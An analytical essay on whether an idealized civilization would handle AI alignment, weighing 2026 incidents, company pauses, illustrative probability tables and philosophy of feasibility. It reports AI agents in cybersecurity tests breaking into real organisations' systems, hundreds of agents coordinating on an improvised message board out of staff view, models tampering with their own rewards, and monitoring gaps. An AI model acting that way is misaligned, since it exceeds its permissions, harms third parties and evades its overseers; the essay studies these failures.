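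The title's "well-characterized" is an important limit, because somebody has to know about a fault and build a test for it before an agent can train it away. No benchmark exists for the fault that most worries Yudkowsky, an AI that behaves well until it can overthrow its makers. Anthropic also says it has not tested whether the fixes would last through further reinforcement learning, which a developer would need to know before relying on them.

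*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that such results will extend to harder research. It focuses on research that looks compelling but contains errors that neither people nor AIs notice, setting aside sabotage by the AI researchers and cases where everyone knows they have found no solution. Much alignment research involves judgements that are hard to check, so the developer might become confident in a system that isn't aligned. In Carlsmith's terms, the developer would think its safety range had grown when it hadn't.

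Faster safety research also helps less if AI speeds up everything else. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, published by WPXI. METR's researchers thought that much of the speed-up came from AI itself. Safety depends on whether the safety range grows faster than the capability frontier, and the experiment with the ten faults measured only one of the two.

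### Risk evaluation

Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can break into computers. They switch off the usual safeguards to measure its full ability, which is safe only if the model can't reach real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three cases in which Claude could. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the tests, it did have access, and it broke into the systems of three real organisations.

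The organisational failures were fairly ordinary. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Nobody checked that configuration carefully enough, and for most evaluations the company reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar problem. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April. In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, complained that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would have caught the incidents. The review also missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. That result is reassuring about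 the past, but Anthropic's tests before release hadn't revealed that its models would behave this way.

OpenAI's incident was larger. In July, agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team had noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents were reaching the internet when they shouldn't. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know the message board existed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue.

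OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of trouble. It used them on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations. It believes its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. So OpenAI had much of the information and tooling it needed to see the danger, but it had no rule that anyone who saw a problem had to tell someone with the authority to stop the run. It has since adopted a rule that staff should pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

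METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour independently and without payment. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and 700 joined the attack. Under the agreement with OpenAI, the investigation did not cover how well the safeguards worked, how OpenAI had conducted its own investigation, or whether its planned fixes would help. We therefore rely mostly on OpenAI's own account of the organisation.

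Other developers had similar trouble. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists one break-in by a Meta model and three in May by Google's Gemini. Meta blamed its model's break-in on a misconfiguration in a test that Irregular was running. Google disclosed the Gemini break-ins in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them.

### Restraint

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, in September 2023, according to its page of voluntary commitments. The policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate, but the February 2026 version dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead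 over a competitor.

On paper, that is a clear loss of restraint. In practice, both Anthropic and OpenAI stopped or delayed more work in 2026 than the change would suggest:

| When | Who | What they stopped or delayed |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Changes to its reinforcement learning environments, for about a month |
| July and August | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks |
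| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run |
| September | OpenAI | Training of its latest models |
| September | OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, by at least six weeks |

Developers have sometimes given up substantial product work and training time for safety or security. During the spring, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI also shifted resources towards safety in August. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that the September pause was the company's second in three months. OpenAI then halted the rollout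 of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. The model's capability had apparently improved more than its reliability in staying within its permissions.

OpenAI's pauses followed alarming behaviour by its models, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that no incident prompted the six-week pretraining pause listed last in the table. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that the next models required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". Pausing for that reason is close to what Carlsmith means by restraint. However, *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) notes that smaller-scale research continued and would make up for some of the delay.

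Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That may be true by the standards of the race, but six weeks is only about 1 percent of the decade that Greenblatt's Plan A and *AI 2040* allow. Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* notes that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. Since the chief executive has said what a more careful actor would do, ignorance can't explain the shorter wait, which UNN attributes to commercial pressure. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 percent on the day he announced these measures. One day's price can move for many reasons, but investors evidently didn't regard the delay as ruinous.

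None of these decisions binds a rival. In August, Anthropic said that some of its senior leaders and many of its employees had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter calling for more coordination on the speed of AI development. The company itself wanted the industry to adopt a lawful and verifiable mechanism "as soon as possible". By November, Amodei argued that only legislation could ensure everyone complied, though he still called a full halt "both infeasible and undesirable". Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI replied within hours, proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become.

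The American government had by then produced something much weaker. On 29 September, Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, though NDTV Profit quotes Trump as calling it "morally binding". Other officials have mostly acted after the fact. For example, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, and Casar's office wrote to Anthropic. Britain's AI Security Institute found an incident involving Claude Mythos 5 in its own testing, which is a more useful kind of involvement because the government was looking for problems itself.

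Individual companies therefore have a better record of restraint than companies as a group. Companies have stopped for a few weeks several times when they were worried, but nobody has yet made a competitor stop or shown that they could hold back for years.

### Hard problem or careless developer

Anthropic has changed its explanation of its own incidents. In July it thought they were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning people had set up the tests badly and the models had behaved more or less reasonably. In August it blamed both operational security and the models. Its later assessment withdrew the July judgement because it had relied on what the models said they believed. The company now thinks that the models' reasoning was biased towards concluding that the real internet was a simulation, and that the models were willing to do harm to finish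 a task.

A failure can come from a hard problem, a careless developer or both, and we can't tell which from the failure alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the problem is either mild or hard, the developer is either careful or careless, and all four combinations start out equally likely. The third column gives the chance of a serious incident within a year. The last column gives the probability of each combination after such an incident. By Bayes' rule, we multiply each combination's starting probability by its chance of an incident, then divide by the sum of those products, 48.75 percent.

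| | Chance beforehand | Chance of an incident | Chance after an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild problem, careful developer | 25% | 5% | 2.6% |
| Mild problem, careless developer | 25% | 50% | 25.6% |
| Hard problem, careful developer | 25% | 50% | 25.6% |
| Hard problem, careless developer | 25% | 90% | 46.2% |

The incident raises the chance that the problem is hard from 50 to 72 percent, and the chance that the developer is careless by the same amount. Someone who already suspected either explanation can fairly cite the incident as evidence, and the most likely combination is that both explanations are true.

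Now suppose investigators find that the developer was careless. The chance that the problem is hard falls from 72 to 64 percent, because carelessness explains some of what happened. It stays above the original 50 percent because, in this example, even a careless developer is more likely to have an incident when the problem is hard. If careless developers had incidents equally often on hard and easy problems, it would return to 50. If the investigators had found that the developer was careful, the chance would have risen to 91 percent. So people who respond to every incident by pointing out how careless the company was are raising something relevant, but they usually overestimate how much it matters.

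The best evidence comes from what happens when the careless developer becomes careful. If it has another serious incident in the following year, the chance that the problem is hard rises from 64 to 95 percent. If it has none, the chance falls to 49 percent. A year without an incident is weaker evidence because, in this example, a careful developer has a 50 percent chance of avoiding one even if the problem is hard.

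This is hard to apply to real companies for two reasons. Next year's models will be more capable, so another incident might mean the problem has become harder rather than always having been hard. And after any failure, someone can say the developer still wasn't careful enough, unless people have specified in advance what would count as careful enough.

One way round the first difficulty is to keep the model the same and change how carefully people treat it. OpenAI did this with an evaluation based on its incident. It found that models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and instructions that OpenAI's customers get. Anthropic reran parts of the incident involving Claude Opus 4.7 with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, and the model went ahead much less often. Both results favour carelessness as the explanation,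 since the developers could have taken these precautions beforehand.

Claude Mythos 5 responded differently to the same kind of test. When Anthropic edited the evidence to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, the model acknowledged more possible harm but hardly changed its behaviour. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Clearer instructions might still have prevented the incident, but discounting evidence of harm is an alignment failure even in a badly configured test. Anthropic searched the model's training but couldn't find a single root cause.

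Some evidence also suggests that cleaning up training environments prevents a good deal of misalignment. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, that model attacked outside systems and tampered with its own rewards. The same model before this training and several of the company's public models didn't misbehave to the same degree. Anthropic's cleanup in the spring flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use. The company suspects that this prevented worse incidents, and that the flaws the cleanup missed contributed to the ones that happened.

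Failures have become less common in newer models but still occur. In a simulation based on its incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic warns that it doesn't know how well this predicts behaviour outside simulations. Taken at face value, the results suggest that more care helps a lot but that the problem isn't trivial. If the rate were still about 30 percent after two more generations of models, with training aimed at exactly this fault, that would be much stronger evidence that the problem is hard.

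Models from four developers broke into real systems within a few months, but this is weaker evidence that the problem is hard for everyone than four independent failures would be. Irregular was involved in testing both Anthropic's and Meta's models, and the companies copy one another's methods, so one bad practice could account for several of the failures.

Successes are ambiguous too. In July, Anthropic took some comfort from an unreleased model that had stopped its attack once it realised the target was real. When the company later reran that incident from various points, the model kept attacking most of the time, so the good outcome may have been luck. *Playing in the dark* makes the general point that "apparent success is weak evidence of skill". It gives the example of American officials who ran the Vietnam War by casualty figures and sortie rates, which kept improving while the United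 States lost the war.

A few failures can be explained without appealing to the difficulty of alignment. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in which filters that Anthropic already had didn't run on conversations with its contractors. For the other incidents, according to The Decoder, METR has proposed questions that would help identify the cause, including whether investigators can trace the behaviour to particular training runs, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably remove the cause. A fault looks like carelessness if it comes from one bad training run, and more like a hard problem if it appears unexpectedly in well-run training.

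### Bridges and bed nets

Yudkowsky argued in *Time* in 2023 that if people held work on artificial general intelligence to the engineering standards that apply to a bridge for a couple of thousand cars, the entire field would have to close the next day. The 2026 record mostly supports his criticism of the standard of care. Checking that a test environment is cut off from the internet is about as basic as checking what load a bridge will carry, and for months nobody at Anthropic or its contractor did it properly. The White House accord also gives nobody the kind of power over a model that inspectors have to close a bridge.

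The comparison is slightly unfair, since bridge standards are so high partly because earlier bridges collapsed. In 1879 the Tay Bridge in Scotland fell in a storm, killing everyone on the train crossing it. An inquiry concluded that the designer had made no allowance for wind and that the builders had done poor work. It could blame them rather than the difficulty of the task because engineers roughly understood the effects of wind and other bridges had survived storms. Nobody has an aligned superintelligence that could serve as a similar comparison if another one failed.

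The comparison also can't show that more care would be enough. Yudkowsky doesn't think it would, since he expects many of the wiser worlds he imagines to die too. The comparison supports the claim that developers are careless, but showing that alignment is hard requires a separate argument.

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2023 that even actors this far from ideal may succeed. Even assuming that the communities working on AI risk would hardly grow and would make no surprising discoveries, he gave humanity more than a 10 percent chance of avoiding an AI takeover. He thinks most successful human ventures look like a mess from close up, including the eradication of smallpox, and that flawed protection can still work, as when a bed net with large holes keeps someone from catching malaria.

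He argues that AIs at roughly human level might be easy to align with fairly simple measures, such as intensive testing and using AIs to look for faults in other AIs. If aligned AIs then greatly outnumbered misaligned ones, they could do a lot of safety research, help enforce standards, or demonstrate the danger convincingly enough for governments to act. A civilization could succeed this way without being especially wise, provided alignment was at the easier end of the range of difficulty.

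Karnofsky considers three main objections: AIs may become vastly superhuman before anyone has aligned a human-level one, human-level ability may bring dangerous ambitions with it, and a few misaligned AIs may be able to do enormous damage even when aligned ones outnumber them. He thinks each is less than 50 percent likely to be right. That is weak support, because any one of them could be fatal. If each had an illustrative 40 percent chance of being right, and they were independent, the chance that all three were wrong would be 0.6³, or about 22 percent. That is above his 10 percent, but still far from safe.

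The record since 2023 supports one part of his case and weakens another. He hoped that AIs would take over much of the research, and in the work on ten alignment faults they have begun to, at least where the faults are easy to measure. He also thought it a good sign that the best models of the time had gone through very little reinforcement learning, but he guessed that this would change. It has, and both OpenAI and Anthropic now think that flawed reinforcement learning contributed to their models' misbehaviour.

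Karnofsky's view also fits better with a world in which developers can learn from survivable failures. The 2026 incidents were such failures, and the companies changed their practices afterwards. An investigator of the Hugging Face attack, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

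## What an ideal benchmark hides about difficulty

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were not careful enough, had too little time, and had no way to hold back their rivals. The ideal civilization has none of these problems, and it usually has cleverer researchers as well. If it would succeed where we would fail, we still don't know which of its advantages would make the difference.

### Which advantage does the work

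The obvious way to find out is to change one advantage at a time. Suppose success requires enough time to finish the research, enough talent to find a method that works, enough caution to use it properly, and enough coordination to stop a careless rival from building a dangerous AI first. To illustrate with invented numbers, say the ideal civilization has a 95 percent chance of meeting each of these four requirements, and our chances are lower. If the requirements are independent, multiplying the chances gives us an 8 percent chance of success and the ideal civilization an 81.5 percent chance.

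| Advantage | Our chance of having enough | Our success if we gain only this | The ideal civilization's success if it drops to our level on only this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 40% | 19.0% | 34.3% |
| Talent | 80% | 9.5% | 68.6% |
| Caution | 50% | 15.2% | 42.9% |
| Coordination | 50% | 15.2% | 42.9% |

The gap between the two civilizations is about 73 points. Giving our civilization each advantage on its own produces gains that total only 27 points, while taking each one away from the ideal civilization produces losses that total 137. Extra time adds 11 points for a civilization that is weak in everything else and 47 for one that is strong in everything else, so no single number describes how much of the gap is due to time. We can still rank the advantages in this experiment, with time first and talent last.

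Real plans often have this all-or-nothing structure. *We need breadth first AI safety plans* counts eight conditions in Google's April 2025 safety plan and points out that the plan fails if any one of them does. If the conditions were independent and each had a 90 percent chance of holding, the chance that all eight held would be 43 percent.

Advantages can also substitute for one another, and then adding up their separate contributions overstates their combined effect. One of Google's eight conditions concerns a "bootstrapper", an early AI that helps align later ones. The condition holds if developers can align the bootstrapper, if its misalignment would be easy to spot, or if it doesn't need to be aligned. Suppose each alternative has an independent 50 percent chance. Together, they give the condition an 87.5 percent chance of holding. Adding their separate contributions gives 150 points,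 but removing one from the full set lowers the chance by only 12.5 points.

Some existing plans come close to changing one advantage at a time. The roadmap for alignment research that accompanies *AI 2040* describes a fairly cautious company with very little time. According to *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, its leaders would accept large sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months, but competitors will overtake them within 1 to 12 months. Even if the company follows the roadmap, "arguably the most likely outcome" is that a misaligned AI takes over. The main *AI 2040* scenario adds a decade and a deal with China, and Kokotajlo puts its risk of catastrophe at roughly 15 percent. On these judgements, a company's caution is far from enough without time or coordination. The comparison is imperfect because the roadmap also assumes that the company leans towards going ahead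 and will run a large risk of takeover to improve its chances of winning.

More caution might not rescue the company either. The roadmap describes what it calls self-immolation, in which the leader stops making its AI more capable, lets its rivals overtake it, and puts everything into safety research that it can hand to whoever is then in front. The rivals might not use that research well, and the leader would no longer have any influence over what they did. The value of caution depends heavily on coordination, since a leader that paused under a working agreement would not be overtaken and would give up much less.

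Talent without caution may even do harm. In the online discussion with the AI Futures Project, a supporter of a much longer halt argued that people could use the extra decades to make humans more intelligent. One of the scenario's authors doubted that this would help, because genetically enhanced children might simply race to superintelligence and get there sooner. He noted that many of the people now racing at OpenAI and Anthropic are already very clever. He also thought that raising everyone's intelligence by three standard deviations (about 45 IQ points) would take at least 40 years or so, even if everything moved extremely quickly.

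People who use the benchmark can reply that they never meant to divide the credit among the advantages. They might add that the advantages come together anyway. A civilization usually gets ten years of lead time by coordinating, so few realistic cases have the time without the coordination. That seems right, and it is a good enough answer if the claim is only that some civilization would succeed. But people often go on to recommend one particular thing, such as a treaty or more research money. They then need to know what it would add to our present situation, and an ideal civilization that already has everything else is a bad guide to that.

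### One point on a curve

Even if lead time were the only thing that mattered, knowing how the ideal civilization would do wouldn't show how much a year or two is worth. An advocate of Plan A made this point in an online argument with a supporter of a global shutdown, writing that the important thing is the curve of how the likelihood of alignment success changes with the years of lead time spent during the takeoff. The advocate thought that going from no lead time to years or decades of it would improve the odds substantially, and that only someone who held a very strong version of "current plans are doomed" should give up Plan A. The advocate's side was trying to survey the thinkers it most respected about the shape of the curve. It doesn't seem to have published any results as of October 2026, and any results would be the opinions of people it had picked.

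The benchmark is one point at the far end of this curve. To see how little that settles, take two forecasters with invented views. Both think a civilization with no lead time has a 10 percent chance of success and one with 20 years has a 90 percent chance. The first forecaster thinks each year halves the remaining gap. The second thinks the early years achieve almost nothing, and that the gain grows with the square of the time. With t as the number of years, their curves are:

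early gains: p = 0.9 − 0.8 / 2^t

late gains: p = 0.1 + 0.8 × (t / 20)²

| Years of lead time | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early gains | 10% | 50% | 70% | 88% | 90% | 90% |
| Late gains | 10% | 10% | 11% | 15% | 30% | 90% |

Suppose a campaigner can either secure one extra year for certain or take a 10 percent chance of a 20-year treaty, with nothing if it fails. The treaty campaign is worth an expected 8 points on both curves, while the single year is worth 40 points on the early curve and 0.2 on the late one. The forecasters agree about the ideal civilization, and even about our own, but they would give the campaigner opposite advice. They would also disagree about Plan A, because its ten years capture nearly all the benefit on the early curve but only a quarter of it on the late one, where stopping at ten years would be a serious mistake.

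Published estimates mostly cover the two extremes, a race and much slower development. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a loss of control is more likely than not if the race continues as it is now, because progress would be too fast and the systems' work too complex for people to understand. Together with his 15 percent for Plan A, that gives rough estimates for two development timelines that differ by about a decade. Thomas Larsen, also of the AI Futures Project, similarly contrasted development spread over "maybe a decade or so" with development in a single year when he spoke to Axios. Neither comparison shows how much it would help to take two years instead of one.

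The same thing happens when people discuss effort instead of time. A reader of Soares's essay on the hard parts of alignment asked how much doom would remain if alignment and capabilities research swapped their current resources. A defender of the essay answered that this would raise the odds of success enormously. The reader replied that everyone agreed it would help, and that the question had been how much.

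Years of lead time also differ in value. The *AI 2040* roadmap recommends that a company save most of its pause until its AIs are good enough to automate safety research, because a month of work will produce more then than it does today. A supporter of Plan A used similar reasoning against a reader who wanted to dismantle the world's chip factories, saying that years in which AI hardly improves and does little useful work would bring much less benefit. The reader thought a long pause would be valuable regardless, because the world might grow more peaceful over the next century by as much as Europe has since 1926. The two would draw different curves even if they agreed on every technical question, because the supporter is counting years of AI-assisted research and the reader is counting years of ordinary history.

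The curve might also turn downwards. Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten that the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years, and that New START, the last big nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, was suspended from 2023 and expired in 2026. A longer delay also leaves more time for dangers that a good AI could help with, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Alexander expects the risk from AI to fall with delay and these other risks to rise until they are equal, though he thinks that takes decades.

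To add this to the illustration, we can suppose that an unrelated disaster has a 1 percent chance of ending the project each year. On the early curve, the best delay is then about six years, which gives an 84 percent chance of surviving both dangers. Waiting all 20 years would lower that chance to 74 percent. On the late curve, waiting the full 20 years is still best. A benchmark that gives its civilization "as long as it needs" leaves out this trade-off because it assumes that waiting carries no risk.

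Since nobody knows the curve, it matters which plans people can change later. *Analysis of global AI governance strategies* finds that countries developing AI cooperatively could move to a moratorium fairly easily by tightening their controls step by step. A country that races for a unilateral advantage would find it much harder to change course, because it would already have undermined the trust that cooperation requires.

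Anyone who recommends a particular length of delay has already assumed something about the shape of the curve. This holds even if, as a defender of the benchmark could say, one point is all anyone can honestly offer and drawing the rest would be false precision. I do think most forecasters would be embarrassed to defend the middle of their curves.

### How often the ideal civilization fails

A manageable problem can still end badly, just as some patients die of diseases that doctors call manageable. But Greenblatt puts the risk of takeover under his best plan at 7 percent, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of catastrophe under his at 15 percent. No government would knowingly accept that much danger from a power station. Yudkowsky expects many of his better worlds to fail.

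People get used to figures like these. One AI safety researcher, who had written a plan for developers in bad circumstances, later said he had lost sight of how terrible a 10 to 20 percent chance of takeover is. His estimate had once been much higher, and he spent much of his time arguing with people whose estimates were still that high. Comparing the ideal civilization with ours can have the same effect, because a 15 percent risk looks almost comfortable next to one described as "more likely than not".

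Small risks also add up for a careful civilization, because it does things in stages. The governments in Plan A repeatedly raise the limit on AI capabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that they take ten dangerous steps and each has a 98 percent chance of going well. They would then fail about 18 percent of the time (1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 0.18), even though each decision might look manageable to the people making it. To keep the total risk just under 1 percent, each step would need a 99.9 percent chance of going well.

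The ideal civilization's remaining risk is arguably the most informative number in the comparison. It excludes the faults we blame for our own situation, so it should be the best available measure of how hard the technical problem is. Remaining risk is a weaker measure for Plan A, where only America is wise, because some of it may come from the deal collapsing. The advocate who wanted the survey also said that the deal often breaks down in war games. Kokotajlo's total would be 15 points whether ten of them came from the deal collapsing or from AIs that the researchers wrongly believed they had aligned, but the technical problem would look fairly tractable in the first case and much harder in the second.

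### Who uses the technology

In *Safety isn't safety without a social model* (2024), the AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that no technical advance in AI is safe in itself, because its effect depends on who gets it and what they do with it. In his view, the discussion above leaves out half the problem, because it treats alignment as something a civilization either achieves or doesn't, and assumes the AI is safe once it does.

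Critch's main example is the ability to make an AI do what its user wants. Companies use every improvement almost at once to release products faster and to build tools that speed up their own programmers, so work on alignment nearly always brings more powerful AI closer. An obedient AI can also help its user build an unsafe one, for instance by writing the code. Even so, Critch was happy that OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public so quickly, and he thinks that developing powerful AI earlier could sometimes be safer, because it would have less spare computing power to exploit. He objects that researchers look for a field that is certain to help humanity so that they won't have to think about corporate ethics or geopolitics. He says no such field exists, and that researchers have to work out how people will actually use their results.

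In his talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, the AI researcher David Krueger describes one way that better alignment could make things worse, which he calls the "ditch of danger". Nobody wants to deploy a badly aligned system. As its alignment improves, the system starts to do useful things, and companies have a strong incentive to deploy it even though it isn't trustworthy and nobody understands how it works.

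Suppose, for example, that a model fails seriously in 20 percent of uses, so nobody uses it and it does no harm. (The numbers here are invented.) Researchers get the rate down to 2 percent, customers use the model a million times, and there are 20,000 serious failures. At 0.001 percent, they use it ten million times, and there are 100. A civilization that refused to deploy the model until its failure rate was tiny would avoid the 20,000 failures, and every improvement in alignment would make that civilization safer. In a civilization that deploys things as soon as they are useful, the same research increases the damage before reducing it. Someone who judges the research by what the ideal civilization would do with it will miss that increase.

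Krueger also asks whom the AI should obey. If it obeys its developer, he expects an extreme concentration of power. If it obeys its users, the result may look a little like anarchy, although society might adapt its norms if the change were smooth enough. This choice rarely arises in an imagined ideal civilization, because its developers and users are generally assumed to be equally wise.

One of Critch's readers objected that if an AI does what its user wants and the user destroys the world, we should say that people aligned the AI and things went wrong anyway. On this view, separating alignment from what users do with AI is useful as long as AIs that obey nobody are a much bigger danger than AIs that obey the wrong people. Making AIs more obedient would then help on balance, even if it also sped up development. Another reader thought Critch's "myths" were only approximations of the kind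 science routinely uses, such as treating ball bearings as perfect spheres, which is usually good enough.

The best reply is that some technical facts don't depend on who uses the technology, such as how often a given training method produces an AI that resists shutdown. Critch can accept this, because his claim is about whether an advance helps humanity, not whether it works.

The Edinburgh Futures Institute offers examples from older technologies, and they support both sides. Engineers designed seatbelts and crash-test dummies around the average male body, and women died in crashes at much higher rates. Manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood, without making sure they worked on darker skin, and during the covid pandemic the devices routinely missed dangerously low oxygen levels in patients with darker skin. In both cases narrow technical experts overlooked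 people who would depend on their work. But an oximeter's error on darker skin is itself a technical fact, and tests on the right population would have shown it.

There is also a practical reason to keep technical safety within limits. *Risk of What* argues that AI safety should cover psychological as well as physical harm, but not harm to whole social systems as such. Otherwise, safety engineers would have to prevent a huge range of bad outcomes, and their methods for identifying and evaluating risks would be inadequate. A developer can't test whether a model will weaken democracy over twenty years the way it can test whether the model obeys a shutdown command.

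It is reasonable to set aside the social effects of AI while researching technical safety. But it is a mistake to leave them out when claiming that alignment would be manageable for a better civilization, because part of what makes that civilization better is what it would do with an aligned AI. Plan A is more careful about this than most ideals. It warns that safe AIs could still start an arms race if they made one country grow much faster than another. If America's economy grew by 150 percent a year and China's by 100 percent, the ratio of America's economy to China's would increase about ninefold in ten years. The plan therefore confines this kind of growth to special zones that every country can monitor. A civilization might solve the technical problem of alignment and still fail without this precaution.

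### What the benchmark does show

If alignment were impossible, an ideal civilization that built a superintelligence would fail just as we would. So anyone who gives such a civilization a real chance of success has to accept that our own failure wouldn't show that alignment is impossible. This rules out the fatalistic view that companies could not have done anything differently.

Some of the risk also comes from choices. If Kokotajlo's "more likely than not" means 50 percent, the lowest figure it allows, then his 15 percent for Plan A implies that 35 of the 50 points, or 70 percent of the risk, would disappear if America acted wisely and China agreed to the deal. This estimate is crude, since losing control and suffering a catastrophe may not be the same outcome, and both figures are one man's judgement. But Plan A keeps our laws of physics, our companies and, at the start, our researchers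 and chips. It mostly changes what governments decide to do, whether or not anyone could persuade them to do it. The same subtraction would mean less for dath ilan, because part of its advantage is a cleverer population, which we don't lack by choice.

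## Whether the ideal case is a guide to what to do now

People who believe that a competent civilization would stop developing superintelligence often infer that we should try to stop too. Even their premise is disputable. Dath ilan stops improving its computer chips, but *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review of the AI Futures Project's scenario, predicts that "fairly competent governments" would do something close to Plan A, in which AI development resumes more slowly after a short pause.

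Even if a competent civilization would halt AI development, it is doubtful that this shows we should. A strong swimmer who saw someone drowning would dive in, but a bystander who can't swim should throw a rope. A competent civilization could presumably enforce the halt, maintain it as long as necessary and use the time well. If we can't do those things, its reasons for stopping may not apply to us. So we have to ask whether we could stop, how likely we are to do it, and what would happen if we only partly succeeded.

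### Can't and won't

David Estlund (2011), in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, accepts for the sake of argument that nobody has a duty to do what they can't do, but denies that people escape a duty just because they won't fulfil it. On his account, someone can do something if they would tend to succeed by trying and not giving up. You might draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled pack, but you don't have the ability to, because trying hard wouldn't help. Joe cares so little that he will never try to help his neighbour, but he does have the ability to help her, because he would tend to succeed if he tried.

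The dispute is over cases where people can't bring themselves to act. Estlund imagines a man, Bill, who says he can't stop dumping because he is too selfish to make himself do it. Estlund thinks this is no excuse, though he makes an exception for phobias and compulsions. Wiens (2015) challenges Estlund's claim that people can still do what they can't bring themselves to do, and Estlund (2015) defends it in *Reply to Wiens*.

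By Estlund's test, an AI company can stop its own training. Anthropic and OpenAI both did for some weeks in 2026. A chief executive who says his company can't stop because he couldn't bear to lose its lead is making Bill's excuse. But no company can stop training worldwide, since it would tend to fail however hard it tried. The American and Chinese governments together probably could, by controlling the supply of advanced chips. When Amodei calls a full halt infeasible, he could mean that governments would fail if they tried, which would excuse them, or that they will never try, which wouldn't.

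But Estlund's argument doesn't show that anyone should campaign for a halt. In *Precis of Utopophobia* (2020), Estlund says he is defending high standards of justice and that practical proposals are a separate matter. In the 2011 paper, he calls any institutional proposal "worthless" if it ignores how people will actually behave. So governments could be wrong not to halt AI development even if a campaign to make them halt it would waste money.

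He also points out that we may have to leave an injustice in place because ending it would do more harm. Cutting off thieves' hands might end theft, but our refusal to do it doesn't make theft acceptable. One participant in the online discussion with the AI Futures Project would ideally make it illegal to pay AI researchers or train new ones. Someone could reject that ban as oppressive and still think the research is wrong.

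### How feasible a halt is

Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility* (2012), start from the idea that something is feasible if we could actually bring it about. They propose two tests, which Hamlin quotes in full in *Feasibility Four Ways* (2017). The first is yes-or-no, and an outcome fails if bringing it about would violate a hard constraint, one that nobody can ever break, such as a law of physics. The second is a matter of degree, and one outcome is more feasible than another if the people concerned would be more likely to achieve it, given that they try. It accounts for soft constraints, which vary with circumstances, such as a country's laws and institutions.

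A halt easily passes the first test, because no law of physics requires anyone to train an AI. It also has partial precedents. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about a proposed treaty, mentions the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the conventions against biological and chemical weapons, and the Montreal Protocol, which banned the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The speaker claims only that people have done similar things before "to some extent", and doesn't present the proposed treaty as normal.

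The second test is harder to apply because of the words "given that they try". Hamlin thinks the idea of trying needs much more work, and it is hard to apply to governments. For example, the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its bioweapons programme. It is hard to say whether its government tried to get rid of biological weapons and failed, or never tried.

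*Analyzing Feasibility Constraints* raises a more serious objection. A test that assumes people try misses whatever stops them from trying. That probably includes most of the obstacles to a halt, such as distrust between America and China and the money investors hope to make.

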